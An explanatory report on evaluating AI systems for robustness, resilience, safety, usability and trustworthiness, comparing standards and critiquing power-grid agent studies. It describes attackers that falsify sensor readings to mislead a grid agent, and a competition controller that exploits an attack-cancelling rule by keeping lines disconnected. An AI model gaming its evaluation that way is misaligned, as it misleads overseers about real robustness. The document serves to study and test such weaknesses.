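# Evaluating AI systems for robustness, resilience, safety, user experience and trustworthiness

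## What should an evaluation of an AI system measure besides accuracy?

Evaluating an AI system means collecting evidence about its performance and effects, and judging that evidence against a standard. Developers have long relied mainly on accuracy, the share of test cases a system gets right. Accuracy is still the place to start, but grid operators, hospitals and railways now give AI to staff who act on its output, and the results depend on more than the software. An evaluation protocol is a written procedure for testing under these conditions. It specifies what evaluators test, in which scenarios and with which measures, who runs the tests, and how they judge the results. Evaluators usually test the whole socio-technical system, meaning the AI together with its users, organisation, rules and surroundings.

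In an invented example, a grid company is choosing between two AI assistants, A and B, that recommend how to reroute power when a line overloads. Each gives the right recommendation in 95% of recorded situations. Testers then freeze one voltage sensor so that it keeps sending an old reading. A's accuracy falls to 80% and B's to 92%. After technicians repair the sensor, A returns to 95% within two minutes, but B takes forty because its running estimate of the network's state still includes the old readings. Finally, the testers have experienced operators use each assistant. The operators catch eight of every ten wrong recommendations from A, which displays the readings behind its advice, but only three of every ten from B, which displays a fluent paragraph of reasons.

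With healthy sensors, each assistant makes 50 mistakes per thousand recommendations, and operators miss 10 of A's and 35 of B's. With the frozen sensor, A makes 200 mistakes and B makes 80. If operators keep catching errors at the same rates, they miss 40 of A's and 56 of B's. A control room using B therefore acts on more wrong advice, even though B's accuracy drops less when the sensor freezes. Tests of the software alone can't show this because they don't measure how many mistakes operators catch.

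### The parts of an evaluation protocol

A protocol has six parts. The object is what is being tested, and the protocol must specify whether that includes only the assistant's software or also the display, the operators and the rule about who may overrule the assistant. A scenario describes a situation, including its task, conditions and disturbances, such as the frozen sensor. An indicator, or KPI (key performance indicator), is a defined measure that stands for some quality, such as the share of wrong recommendations that operators catch. It can be a count or an expert's structured judgement. The test procedure specifies who does what and when, including how many operators take part and how much training they get. A threshold is the value of an indicator that separates acceptable from unacceptable results. The report records all of this with the results, so that others can repeat the test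 or dispute it.

The vocabulary for these parts is inconsistent because machine-learning researchers, software engineers and policy people each brought their own. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, propose a common set of terms. They define evaluation as any assessment against criteria, whether or not anyone runs the system, so it includes risk and impact assessment. Testing is narrower and means running the system on chosen cases, each with its inputs, procedure and expected outcome.

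The distinction between verification and validation also matters. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, takes it from software engineering, where verification checks whether a team is building the product correctly and validation checks whether it is building the right product. If the grid company's specification requires 90% accuracy with one dead sensor, B passes verification. B may still fail validation, which depends on whether the control room works better with it.

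Thresholds for acceptable performance are hard to set. A conventional program that sorts a list into the wrong order has a bug, but one wrong answer from a machine-learning model proves much less, as Levene and colleagues point out, because its makers judge it by the proportion of right answers. Somebody therefore has to decide what proportion is enough and which errors are unacceptable whatever the average. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves the choice of both metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives more practical advice. It suggests naming failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, and setting the remaining thresholds by comparison with an earlier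 version, a similar system or human performance. For a grid assistant, one unacceptable failure would be advice to energise a line while a repair crew is working on it. If the earlier version was poor, a threshold based on it will be too easy to meet.

When evaluators set the boundary of what they are testing, they also decide whether to test a model or a system. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. The system is the product that people use, with its data sources, filters, tools and screens. Singapore AISI describes how a model's tendency to invent facts has different effects in different settings. A general-purpose model invents a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot invents a refund policy. An agent, which can take actions, may pay the wrong refund or report a refund that never happened. In Xia and Zhu's example of a parking car, a good score for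 recognising objects does not make the car safe, because it must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles.

Tests therefore need a realistic set-up. Singapore AISI wants evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and stored history, but isolated from live services so that a test cannot cause real damage. Public benchmarks (standard task sets for comparing models) remain useful early on because they are cheap and repeatable, but a strong score does not show that a system is fit for a particular workplace.

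### Robustness, resilience, reliability and safety

Robustness is the ability to maintain performance under a perturbation, which is a deliberate or natural disturbance of the system's inputs or surroundings. Resilience is the ability to adapt to a loss of performance and recover from it. In the invented example, assistant B is more robust because it lost three points of accuracy while A lost fifteen, but A recovers far faster. Reliability is steady service under stated conditions. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the two international standards bodies, ties reliability to a given time interval, which may be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, so "99.9% reliable" means very little without the unit.

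Published definitions separate these qualities less clearly. ISO/IEC define resilience twice. Their governance definition includes quick recovery from a disruptive event, while their systems definition covers maintaining functions and structure through change, and degrading gracefully where necessary, but doesn't mention recovery. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a questionnaire by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed, defines resilience as "robustness when facing changes". NIST describes it as a return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, and Levene and colleagues as recovery from, or adaptation to, unforeseen failures. Assistant B would be the more resilient under the expert group's definition, but A has the better claim under NIST's. Evaluators told only to "test resilience" could therefore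 rank either assistant first.

An earlier vocabulary for AI defined a robust system as one that maintains its performance under "any" circumstances. The 2022 ISO/IEC definition changed this to "a variety of" circumstances. The new standard is more realistic because no finite series of tests could show that a system meets the older one. It also requires evaluators to specify which circumstances they mean.

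In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. A system can be safe without being reliable, like a train that brakes to a halt whenever it loses its signal. Reliability doesn't guarantee safety either, because a controller could carry out a dangerous instruction flawlessly every time.

Testing the AI component alone cannot certify safety, however thorough the tests, because harm can arise from the way people and software interact. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) bases this argument on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Industries that handled hazardous materials in closed, well-understood processes examined each part for possible failures and judged the safety of the whole plant from the combined results. This method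 works less well when software and people interact freely. In the grid example, every component might meet its specification, and the extra errors that get through with B arise from the interaction between a persuasive display and an operator who has no quick way to check it.

Many of the protections also lie outside the model. The High-Level Expert Group asks organisations whether they have a stop button, a duplicate or conventional system to fall back on, and specific training for the people who oversee the AI. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which announces NIST guidance for critical infrastructure, gives the example of optimisation systems that degrade gracefully in bad conditions while alerting human supervisors. Such an alert protects people only if someone on shift has the time and authority to respond. Developers are still responsible, and Weidinger and colleagues stress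 that such interactions, though complex, often remain within developers' control. Component tests also remain necessary. NIST treats validity and reliability as a precondition for every other quality on its list.

### User experience, trust and trustworthiness

User experience is how easy, tiring and satisfying the system is to work with. The nearest term in the ISO/IEC vocabulary is usability, the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context. The users and context need to be specified because a display that suits an engineer in a quiet office may be useless to an operator handling three alarms at four in the morning.

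Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, and it may or may not be justified. Trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify relying on the system. People often use the two words interchangeably, and may then treat a survey showing that staff trust a tool as evidence that the tool is trustworthy.

Levene and colleagues describe a study of automatic parking that illustrates the difference between trust and trustworthiness. The researchers recorded how close the car came to an obstacle before the driver stepped in, and took a shorter distance to mean greater trust. This is a sensible measure of trust, and unlike a questionnaire, it records what drivers did. But it doesn't measure whether the car would have stopped on its own, and if it wouldn't have, the drivers who trusted it most would be the most likely to crash.

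High trust is therefore good only when there is evidence that the system deserves it. An organisation wants appropriate reliance from its staff, meaning that they follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. B's operators could well report more trust than A's, since a fluent explanation is pleasant to read, but they let through more than three times as many errors in normal running. Too little trust is also a problem, because an operator who overrules correct advice loses the benefit of the assistant.

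Trust can also grow for reasons unrelated to performance. Weidinger et al. mention human-like cues in a system's design and the fact that one's friends and colleagues all use it. Understanding a system should increase confidence in it only if the system is good, so NIST slightly overstates the case when it writes that transparency increases confidence by promoting understanding. An operator who understood how B builds its picture of the network should have less confidence in it for forty minutes after a sensor fault.

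ISO/IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The word "verifiable" is valuable because it means trustworthiness must be shown with objective evidence, not reputation. The definition is weaker in its reliance on expectations, which are easy to meet when stakeholders expect little or misunderstand what the system does.

### Three lists of qualities

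Several organizations have tried to fill this gap by listing what a trustworthy system needs. NIST lists seven characteristics. The High-Level Expert Group lists seven requirements, each with its own questions. It revised the questionnaire after a pilot in which, according to the European Commission's *AI HLEG* page, over 350 stakeholders took part. ISO/IEC name fifteen characteristics as examples and do not claim that the list is complete. The table matches the items by subject, though some matches are loose.

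| Subject | NIST | High-Level Expert Group on AI | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, steady performance | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, quality, reliability, robustness |
| Avoiding harm | Safe | Technical robustness and safety | Safety |
| Attack and disruption | Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety | Security, resilience, integrity, availability, authenticity |
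| Human control | – | Human agency and oversight | Controllability |
| Openness | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency | Transparency |
| Answerability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | Accountability |
| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance | Privacy |
| Fair treatment | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | – |
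| Society and environment | – | Societal and environmental well-being | – |
| Ease of use | – | – | Usability |

A dash means only that a list has no separate heading for the subject. NIST, for example, discusses human intervention under safety, and the expert group puts accessibility under fairness. The headings still influence what people test. A team that works only from the NIST or EU list could overlook user experience, and one that works only from the ISO/IEC vocabulary could overlook discrimination. The EU list also puts accuracy, robustness, safety and security under a single requirement, so a summary by requirement would hide the differences between A and B.

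The lists do not specify how much of each quality is enough. The High-Level Expert Group offers its list as a self-assessment tool from which organisations may pick the relevant parts, and it expressly does not guarantee that a system assessed this way is trustworthy. NIST notes that the characteristics often conflict (privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse) and that they rarely all apply in one setting. It also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". These remarks suggest that it is important to decide in advance which characteristics matter in the case at hand, since a failure in any of those ought to count.

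The headings don't come with ready measures either. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 63 publications against the seven EU requirements and found established metrics for fairness, but mostly starting points for the other six. Standards bodies are in a similar position. NIST's *Outline* for a standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation puts specific methods in an appendix because they are diverse and, in some cases, immature.

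### Three layers of evaluation

An evaluator can reach different conclusions about any of these qualities depending on how much of the system's surroundings they consider. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a three-layer framework on this idea. They wrote it for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, but thought it might also work for other kinds of AI.

Capability evaluation covers the AI and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data, filters and energy use. Human interaction evaluation covers whether the system does its job for the people using it, and for which of them. It also includes side effects such as over-reliance, some of which appear only after weeks or months. Systemic impact evaluation covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment, which may add up even when they are too small to detect in any single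 conversation.

Their running example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Only a study with people can show whether readers believe them, which depends on who the readers are and how clearly the product labels its output. Any resulting loss of public trust in the media depends on factors such as fact-checkers and the habits of a whole society. In the grid example, the accuracy figures belong to the capability layer and the operators' catch rates belong to the human interaction layer. Systemic questions would arise if every control room in a region installed B, because the same sensor fault could then produce the same bad advice in many places at once, and operators might slowly lose the skill of working without B.

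Evaluators can work on all the layers at the same time, and the layers overlap. In red teaming, for example, where people try to make a system fail, the outputs are evidence about capability, and the effort the tester needed is evidence about human interaction.

Weidinger and colleagues collected safety evaluations of generative AI in October 2023 and found few studies of human interaction or systemic impact. Three quarters of the evaluations dealt with text output, while four evaluations dealt with audio and none with video. Even the 83 evaluations of how systems portray social groups were narrow in scope, with 17% of them about binary gender and occupation. The counts include only evaluations the researchers knew of and are now three years old. Developers still tend to publish capability results when they announce a model, and other researchers build on what they publish, which is one likely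 cause of these gaps.

Many effects at the systemic layer do not exist until people use the system widely, so before deployment an evaluator has little besides forecasts and the record of comparable technologies. A protocol can still require both, as long as nobody mistakes them for measurements.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among the people who label data for language models, adopts the framework's three layers and treats capability tests as early indicators of harm that cannot establish real-world harm by themselves. Public institutes have moved in the same direction. Singapore AISI traces its 2026 guidance on testing whole systems to a meeting of the directors of an international network for AI measurement, where participants stressed tests that suit a system's setting and reflect real user interactions.

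### From a quality to an indicator

After choosing a quality and a layer, an evaluator still has to decide what to count. Robustness, trust and resilience are constructs, abstract qualities that people can measure only through indicators. Social scientists have had this problem for decades with constructs like democracy and ideology. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts their solution, a scheme that Adcock and Collier published in 2001.

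The scheme has four levels. The first is the background concept, the full range of meanings that people attach to a word. The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the word to things one can observe. The third is the measurement instruments, such as instructions for human raters, scoring rules or software, and the fourth is the measurements they produce. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, puts the criticism most sharply, saying that machine-learning researchers appear to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument.

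Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every notion of what is demeaning. The evaluators narrow it by choosing particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then use research in linguistics and psychology to list patterns that mark demeaning text, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The indicator for each pattern is the number of times it occurs in an output, and the sum of these counts is the measurement for that output. The evaluators don't need to decide who will do the counting until this point. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups know things from experience that others miss, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. The evaluators must also decide which outputs to sample, which determines how far the result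 generalizes.

The same steps would have helped the grid company. "Resilience" is a background concept, "return to normal accuracy after a disturbance ends" is a systematized one, and "minutes from sensor repair until accuracy is back at 95%" is an indicator. By that indicator, A is better because it takes 2 minutes and B takes 40. If the company had instead measured "points of accuracy lost during the disturbance", B would have been better because it lost 3 points and A lost 15. Either indicator could be right, depending on whether a small, lasting loss of accuracy or a large, brief one does more damage on that particular grid. Control-room staff can judge this better than whoever writes the test software. Wallach and colleagues argue more generally that people with no machine-learning background can debate a definition once it stands on its own, whereas most people can't examine one buried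 in code or rating instructions.

There is usually no true score to check the result against, so evaluators have to argue for its validity from several kinds of evidence. Wallach and colleagues list seven. The simplest is face validity, which is whether the definition and instrument look reasonable. A colleague might notice, for instance, that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out common slurs. Content validity is whether the indicators cover the whole construct. Convergent validity requires scores to agree with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity requires them not to track measures of different things too closely. A trust questionnaire would lack discriminant validity if operators' answers merely followed how attractive they found the screen. Predictive validity is whether scores relate to outside events as expected, and hypothesis validity is whether they relate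 to established theory as expected. Consequential validity covers the effects of using the measurements. If managers rewarded operators for every recommendation they overruled, the number of overrulings would rise and soon stop indicating good judgement.

The 2024 version applied these checks to instruments, and the 2025 version also applies them to definitions. Wallach and colleagues add that a pass in one setting does not establish a pass in another. For example, evaluators would need new evidence before using a catch rate from experienced operators in a simulator to describe new recruits on a night shift.

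## How are robustness and resilience measured?

Before testing a system's robustness, an evaluator has to choose which aspect of performance should hold steady and which perturbations it should withstand. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call these choices "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". Nobody can check a claim that the system is robust unless the evaluator has specified both.

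Performance means different things for different systems. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children with a camera system that detects shoplifters. The filter has to block harmful videos even if it also blocks many harmless ones, while a shop may accept false alarms if the system catches most thieves.

The choice of metric can also change which threat looks worst. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) describes two methods of tampering with the inputs to a learned voltage controller on a model network with 123 nodes and 20 solar installations. One method lowered the controller's average reward more, while the other caused substantially more voltage violations. If the controller's purpose is to keep voltages within limits, an evaluator who looked only at rewards would have misjudged which attack was worse.

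Perturbations can be natural, like noise or a broken sensor, or adversarial, meaning designed to cause errors. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One team attacked a kidney cancer classifier with six kinds of deliberate manipulation. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams reported how well their network separated sick from healthy cases before and after the change. But a good result on American X-rays would not be evidence that the network resists deliberate manipulation.

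### Corrupting the inputs of a grid agent

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) made both choices for an AI that manages congestion on a power grid, keeping lines from carrying more than they safely can. The AI is a reinforcement-learning agent, trained by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. It can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect inside a substation. It is meant to recommend actions to a human dispatcher, who can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for an alternative. The experiments tested the agent without a dispatcher.

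The work is part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for network operation. It responds to Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not specify how to measure robustness.

The test method uses perturbation agents, which are programs that intercept the readings on their way to the AI and change some of them. The simulated grid stays the same, so any harm comes from the AI's response to bad data. For example, a line might carry 80 megawatts while the AI receives a reading of zero. Tjhay and colleagues focused on inputs because they considered the model, its reward function and the control equipment better protected, and because missing or wrong measurements are common on real grids.

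They built three perturbation agents. One produces random faults. The tester sets the probability that it alters one reading at each five-minute step. One time in five it replaces the reading with zero, like a dead sensor, and otherwise it multiplies the reading by a random factor. Each fault lasts six steps (half an hour) on average, so faults overlap. At a probability of 100%, about six readings are wrong at any moment, and at 20%, about one is.

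At every step, the gradient attacker estimates how a small change in each reading would affect the AI's preference for its best action, then shifts the readings to weaken that preference. It keeps each reading within 10% of the true value because earlier research had found that a grid's own error checks miss changes of up to that size.

The learning attacker is itself a reinforcement-learning agent, rewarded for damaging the grid agent's long-term results. It learns both when and how to attack. It can leave the readings unchanged, replace up to three of them with zero or a very large number, or make small changes that push the grid agent towards a particular action.

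The two attackers therefore differ in their limits as well as their skill, since the 10% limit covers only part of what the learning attacker does but everything the gradient attacker does. If the learning attacker does more damage, the reason may be good timing or larger falsifications. A control room that rejects absurd readings would also catch some of the learning attacker's falsifications. To measure how much timing matters, an evaluator would have to give both attackers the same limits.

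Any robustness result also depends on how good the attackers were. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) tests controllers from three training methods against attackers from different methods, under five wind conditions. One attack made the rear turbine's power reading drop to zero. The best controller's worst result was 8% above the baseline, while the worst results of the other two were losses of 32% and 39%. This comparison is more informative than testing one controller against one attacker, because a weak attacker can make almost any controller look robust.

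### The formulas

Tjhay and colleagues run the grid agent in the same situation with and without perturbations and compare the two runs. In their indicators, R₀(k) is the reward at step k in the undisturbed run and R₁(k) is the reward at that step in the perturbed run, while a₀(k) and a₁(k) are the agent's corresponding actions.

In an invented ten-step run without perturbations, the agent earns 10 points per step, acts twice and does nothing in the other eight steps. When perturbations start after step 2, it earns 10, 10, 8, 6, 4, 6, 8, 10, 10 and 10 points. It acts four times over the whole run, and three of its ten decisions differ from those in the run without perturbations.

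| Indicator | Formula | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Reward difference | Σ R₀(k) − Σ R₁(k) | 100 − 82 = 18 |
| Changed decisions | number of steps where a₁(k) ≠ a₀(k) | 3 |
| Steps survived | number of steps before the grid fails | 10 |
| Reward per action | Σ R(k) ÷ number of steps in which the agent acts | 50 undisturbed, 20.5 perturbed |
| Area between reward curves | ½[g(p) + g(T)] + Σ g(k) for p < k < T, where g(k) = R₀(k) − R₁(k) | 18 |
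| Degradation time | m − p | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Restorative time | r − m | 8 − 5 = 3 |

In the table, p is the point where the perturbations begin, T is the end of the run, m is the point of lowest reward after p, and r is the point of highest reward after m. The first four rows are indicators of robustness and the last three are indicators of resilience. Tjhay and colleagues also record the lowest reward and the highest reward after it, to show how far performance fell and how much of it recovered.

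A further indicator measures how similar a changed decision is to the original one. It is the average of two parts, C for the changes that the two actions make and V for the substations that they affect:

C = ½ (same + ½ near) (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

V = ½ (shared/v₁ + shared/v₂)

"Same" is the number of identical changes, and "near" is the number of changes to the same piece of equipment with a different setting. The two actions make n₁ and n₂ changes in total, at v₁ and v₂ substations, and "shared" is the number of substations they have in common. Suppose each action makes two changes at the same substation. Both put line 1 on busbar 1 (a busbar is the conductor that a substation's lines connect to), but one puts line 4 on busbar 2 and the other on busbar 1. Then C = ½ × 1.5 × 1 = 0.75, V = 1, and the score is 0.875. Two actions at different substations score 0.

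Another measure of resilience compares two states of the grid directly. It treats each state as a list of numbers and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional. This can reveal that the grid has settled into an unusual arrangement even though rewards look normal. However, it misses proportional changes, so a grid in which every number was 10% higher would still score 1. Tjhay and colleagues mention that other distance measures would work. One that responds to size would avoid this problem.

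### Stability, reachability and proof

Several of these indicators correspond to properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023). Changed decisions and action similarity measure stability, which a draft of the standard defines as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change (ISO/IEC, 2022). Steps survived measures reachability, which applies to systems that act on their surroundings repeatedly. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, defines reachability in its robustness guideline as whether a system's decisions lead to a defined set of states, which may be goals to achieve or failures to avoid. In this case, the failure to avoid is a blackout.

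The draft pairs stability with sensitivity. A stable network doesn't respond to changes in its input that are noise, and a sensitive one responds to changes that carry information. The pairing matters because an agent that never did anything would have no changed decisions and so would count as stable.

The standard itself covers how to prove that a network meets a requirement. An engineer models the network mathematically and states the requirement exactly. A formal method then produces a proof, a counterexample or no verdict. The draft's example is whether altering any single pixel could make a network label a picture of a car as something else. According to ISO/IEC, statistical tests can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but only formal analysis can prove it.

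Tjhay and colleagues use simulation to estimate properties taken from the standard. Their results therefore hold for the attacks they ran, and a different attacker might do better. Formal methods would give a stronger guarantee, but ISO/IEC acknowledge that these methods can scale badly.

AESIA similarly separates local from global robustness. A local test might check that the network still recognizes a car in one picture after the picture is rotated by five degrees. A global guarantee has to hold for every input in a defined range, and is harder even to specify. AESIA considers both necessary for a high-risk system, with local tests to find weak points and global guarantees to cover the expected range of inputs.

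### What the grid agent withstood

The experiments used the IEEE 14-bus network, a small standard model of a grid, in the Grid2Op simulator. The grid agent was an existing baseline called the curriculum agent. Tjhay and colleagues averaged results over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks.

With random faults at 20% probability, the agent survived about 95% as long as it did undisturbed. Total reward and survival stayed above 90% in most tests with random faults and the gradient attacker, except when the fault probability was 100%. The learning attacker reduced total reward, survival and reward per action to below 30%.

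| | Random faults, 20% | Random faults, 100% | Gradient attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed decisions per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Similarity per changed decision | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.025 |
| Degradation time (steps) | 479 | 431 | 476 | 424 |
| Restorative time (steps) | 527 | 405 | 467 | 518 |
| Degradations per 1,000 steps | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
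| Area between reward curves per 1,000 steps | 47.4 | 78.0 | 9.8 | 109.3 |

A plain count of changed decisions gives every change the same weight, so it doesn't distinguish a harmless change on a quiet afternoon from a harmful one during an overload. The gradient attacker altered the readings at every step but changed only 1.7 decisions per thousand. The learning attacker changed 53.4 per thousand, still a small share but enough to black out the grid in less than a third of the usual time. Random faults at full strength changed 33.7 per thousand but did far less damage.

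Tjhay and colleagues also worked out which readings were most likely to change a decision when the gradient attacker altered them. The main ones were power line readings and the demand at one substation. This might be the most useful result for the operator of a real grid, because it indicates which sensors to duplicate or protect first.

The paper's example of recovery is one episode under the gradient attacker. The perturbed reward curve starts to separate from the undisturbed one around step 2,800, reaches its lowest point near step 2,990 and peaks near step 3,100. The degradation time is 2,990 − 2,800 = 190 steps, or nearly 16 hours, and the restorative time is 3,100 − 2,990 = 110 steps, or about 9 hours. Both are well under the averages for that attacker, which are 476 and 467 steps.

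### Problems with the indicators

The learning attacker looks the mildest by number of degradations, at 0.38 per thousand steps, probably because its episodes were short. An undisturbed run lasts at most 8,064 steps, so runs under the learning attacker averaged fewer than about 2,420, which works out to less than one degradation per run. A collapse that ends a run may not have counted as a degradation, because no recovery follows it. Anyone who uses this indicator should also report steps survived and count final collapses separately.

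The area between the reward curves also behaves oddly. As the probability of random faults rises from 20% to 100% in steps of 20 points, the area goes from 47 to 146, then 55, 111 and 78, even though the number of changed decisions rises at every step. Chance is a plausible reason for this pattern, since the averages come from 35 episodes and have no error margins. The area calculated from the similarity of grid states rises steadily, from 7.6 to 13.5 on its own scale, so it looks like the more dependable of the two measures here.

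A deeper problem is that the area, which is meant to measure resilience, adds up almost the same reward gaps as the reward difference, which is meant to measure robustness. Over the same steps, the area only changes the sum by giving the first and last steps half weight, and in the invented run both indicators equal 18. They can diverge when a run ends early, depending on whether the evaluator counts the rewards that the agent would have earned after the blackout. This may be why the learning attacker, which destroyed most of the reward, doesn't have the largest area. An indicator of resilience should measure something about time or recovery that the robustness indicator doesn't.

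Degradation time and restorative time are defined differently in the formulas and the results. In the formulas, degradation time is the number of episodes from the start of the perturbations to the worst episode, and restorative time is the number from there to the best later episode. This makes sense for an agent that keeps learning, because its later episodes can improve. But the agent in the experiments had finished training before the tests, and the results count steps within an episode. They therefore describe how quickly the grid returns to normal operation while the bad readings continue. In the control-room example with the frozen sensor, recovery meant the time to return to normal after a repair. A protocol should state which kind of recovery it means, since the same agent could be good at one and poor at another.

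Restorative time also ends at the highest later reward, even if that reward is far below normal. For example, two agents might both fall from 100 points to 60. One climbs to 70 in ten steps and stays there, while the other takes thirty steps to return to 100. The first agent has the shorter restorative time, although it never recovers. Tjhay and colleagues also record the highest reward after the fall, which keeps the first agent from seeming more resilient if people read the two numbers together. A simpler indicator would be the time until performance is back within, say, 5% of normal, with "never" as a possible result.

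Averages can mislead here too. Measured by the similarity of grid states, runs under the learning attacker had 1.04 degradations per thousand steps, each with about 169 steps of decline and 1,057 of recovery on average. That adds up to 1,275 steps in every thousand, so the figures can't all describe a typical run. A few long runs probably dominate the recovery times. The long recovery still matters, because the reward-based measure doesn't show it. That measure puts recovery at 518 steps, no longer than for random faults at 20%.

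Tjhay and colleagues write that the gradient attacker led to longer degradation and restorative periods than the random faults. This is true on average across the five random settings, but two of the five had longer degradation periods than the gradient attacker, and two had longer restorative periods. Without error margins, such a small difference is only weak evidence for the claim.

Reward per action also needs careful interpretation, because it can rise when the agent earns more reward or when it takes fewer actions. It rose above 120% of normal under the gradient attacker, which Tjhay and colleagues take as further evidence of resilience. If total reward stayed at roughly its normal level, the agent must have taken at least a sixth fewer actions. Taking fewer actions saves money if the omitted ones were unnecessary, but it is dangerous if the attack has stopped the agent from acting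 while a line heats up. The ratio would be high in both cases until the line failed.

The similarity score is undefined when one of the two actions is to do nothing, because that action makes no changes and the formula divides by zero. Evaluators have to decide how to score such pairs, and the decision matters because a perturbation can easily turn "do nothing" into another action or the reverse. If these pairs were scored as zero, that could be much of the reason the average score under random faults was only about 0.005.

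### Attacks that depend on the controller

A larger test addresses some of these problems but has a new one. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a competition on a 118-bus network with 186 lines. Each scenario covers one week. The competition's attacker disconnects lines, so the grid itself changes while the readings stay accurate. Before acting, the controller simulates the likely effects of its options and picks the best one.

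To find out which parts of the controller mattered, they ran it on 764 scenarios, removed one part, and ran it again on the same scenarios with the same random seeds. They then compared the scenarios that only one version completed. Without its program for adjusting generators, the controller failed 43 scenarios it had previously completed and completed 19 it had previously failed, an imbalance that would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. Without a routine that keeps generators away from their minimum output, the corresponding numbers were 34 and 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paired runs like these would help show whether the jagged area figures in the 14-bus study are noise.

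One problem is that a controller can influence how often the attacker strikes. In this competition, the software cancels an attack in a region if one of the lines on the attacker's list is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues used this rule by keeping one such line disconnected in each region. The full controller completed 706 of the 764 scenarios and faced 62 attacks in total. Without the deliberate disconnections, it faced 2,378 attacks and still completed 679 scenarios.

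Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that the attack counts measure exposure, not how well the controller withstands an attack, and that an attacker who could choose another line might exploit the weakened network. The 679 completions are arguably better evidence of robustness, since the controller achieved them under heavy attack.

The same rule distorts comparisons between simple controllers. A controller that only reconnected lines completed 92 scenarios, while one that did nothing completed 152. But reconnecting a line exposes its region to attack again, and the reconnecting controller faced 3,513 attacks, compared with 1,226 for the one that did nothing. Evaluators who compare controllers by survival should therefore publish how many attacks each one faced.

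### Thresholds and guidance

None of these indicators has a pass mark. Tjhay and colleagues leave thresholds to future work and want to set them with grid decision-makers. Their agent would pass if it had to keep 90% of normal survival under random faults at 20% probability, but it would fail by more than 60 points if it had to keep 90% against every attacker tested.

AESIA's guideline gives a procedure for setting such requirements but lets the provider choose the numbers. The guideline grew out of Spain's pilot programme for testing AI under supervision and isn't legally binding. The provider first sets robustness objectives and chooses indicators for them. It then plans and runs experiments, analyses the results against the indicators, interprets them and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider changes the objectives, the experiments or the data and repeats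 the process. The technical documentation has to give minimum acceptable values. When the system can't meet them, there must be a way to notify a human operator or shut the system down.

One of AESIA's worked examples is a system that helps police detect false crime reports. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each at random, and checks how the system's output changes. The worst error, already identified in the risk analysis, is to classify a true report as false, because nobody would then deal with it properly. The example covers both questions that Tamponi and colleagues ask. The guideline gives much less detail on reinforcement learning, for which it recommends tests in simulation and in the real world, with metrics suited to the task.

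ISO/IEC (2025) have drafted a third part of the 24029 series, on statistical methods, which would make some of this stricter. Developers would have to specify the perturbations at the start, based on where the system will be used, and justify their thresholds in writing. Testers would examine each perturbation separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. The random faults in the 14-bus study mix dead sensors with inaccurate ones, so a maintenance team can't tell from the results which kind does more harm. Testing each kind separately, and then both together, would show this.

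The draft, which may still change, also distinguishes conditions inside a system's intended domain from those outside it. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. For a grid agent, a frozen sensor would be inside and a new power line that was not in its training might be outside.

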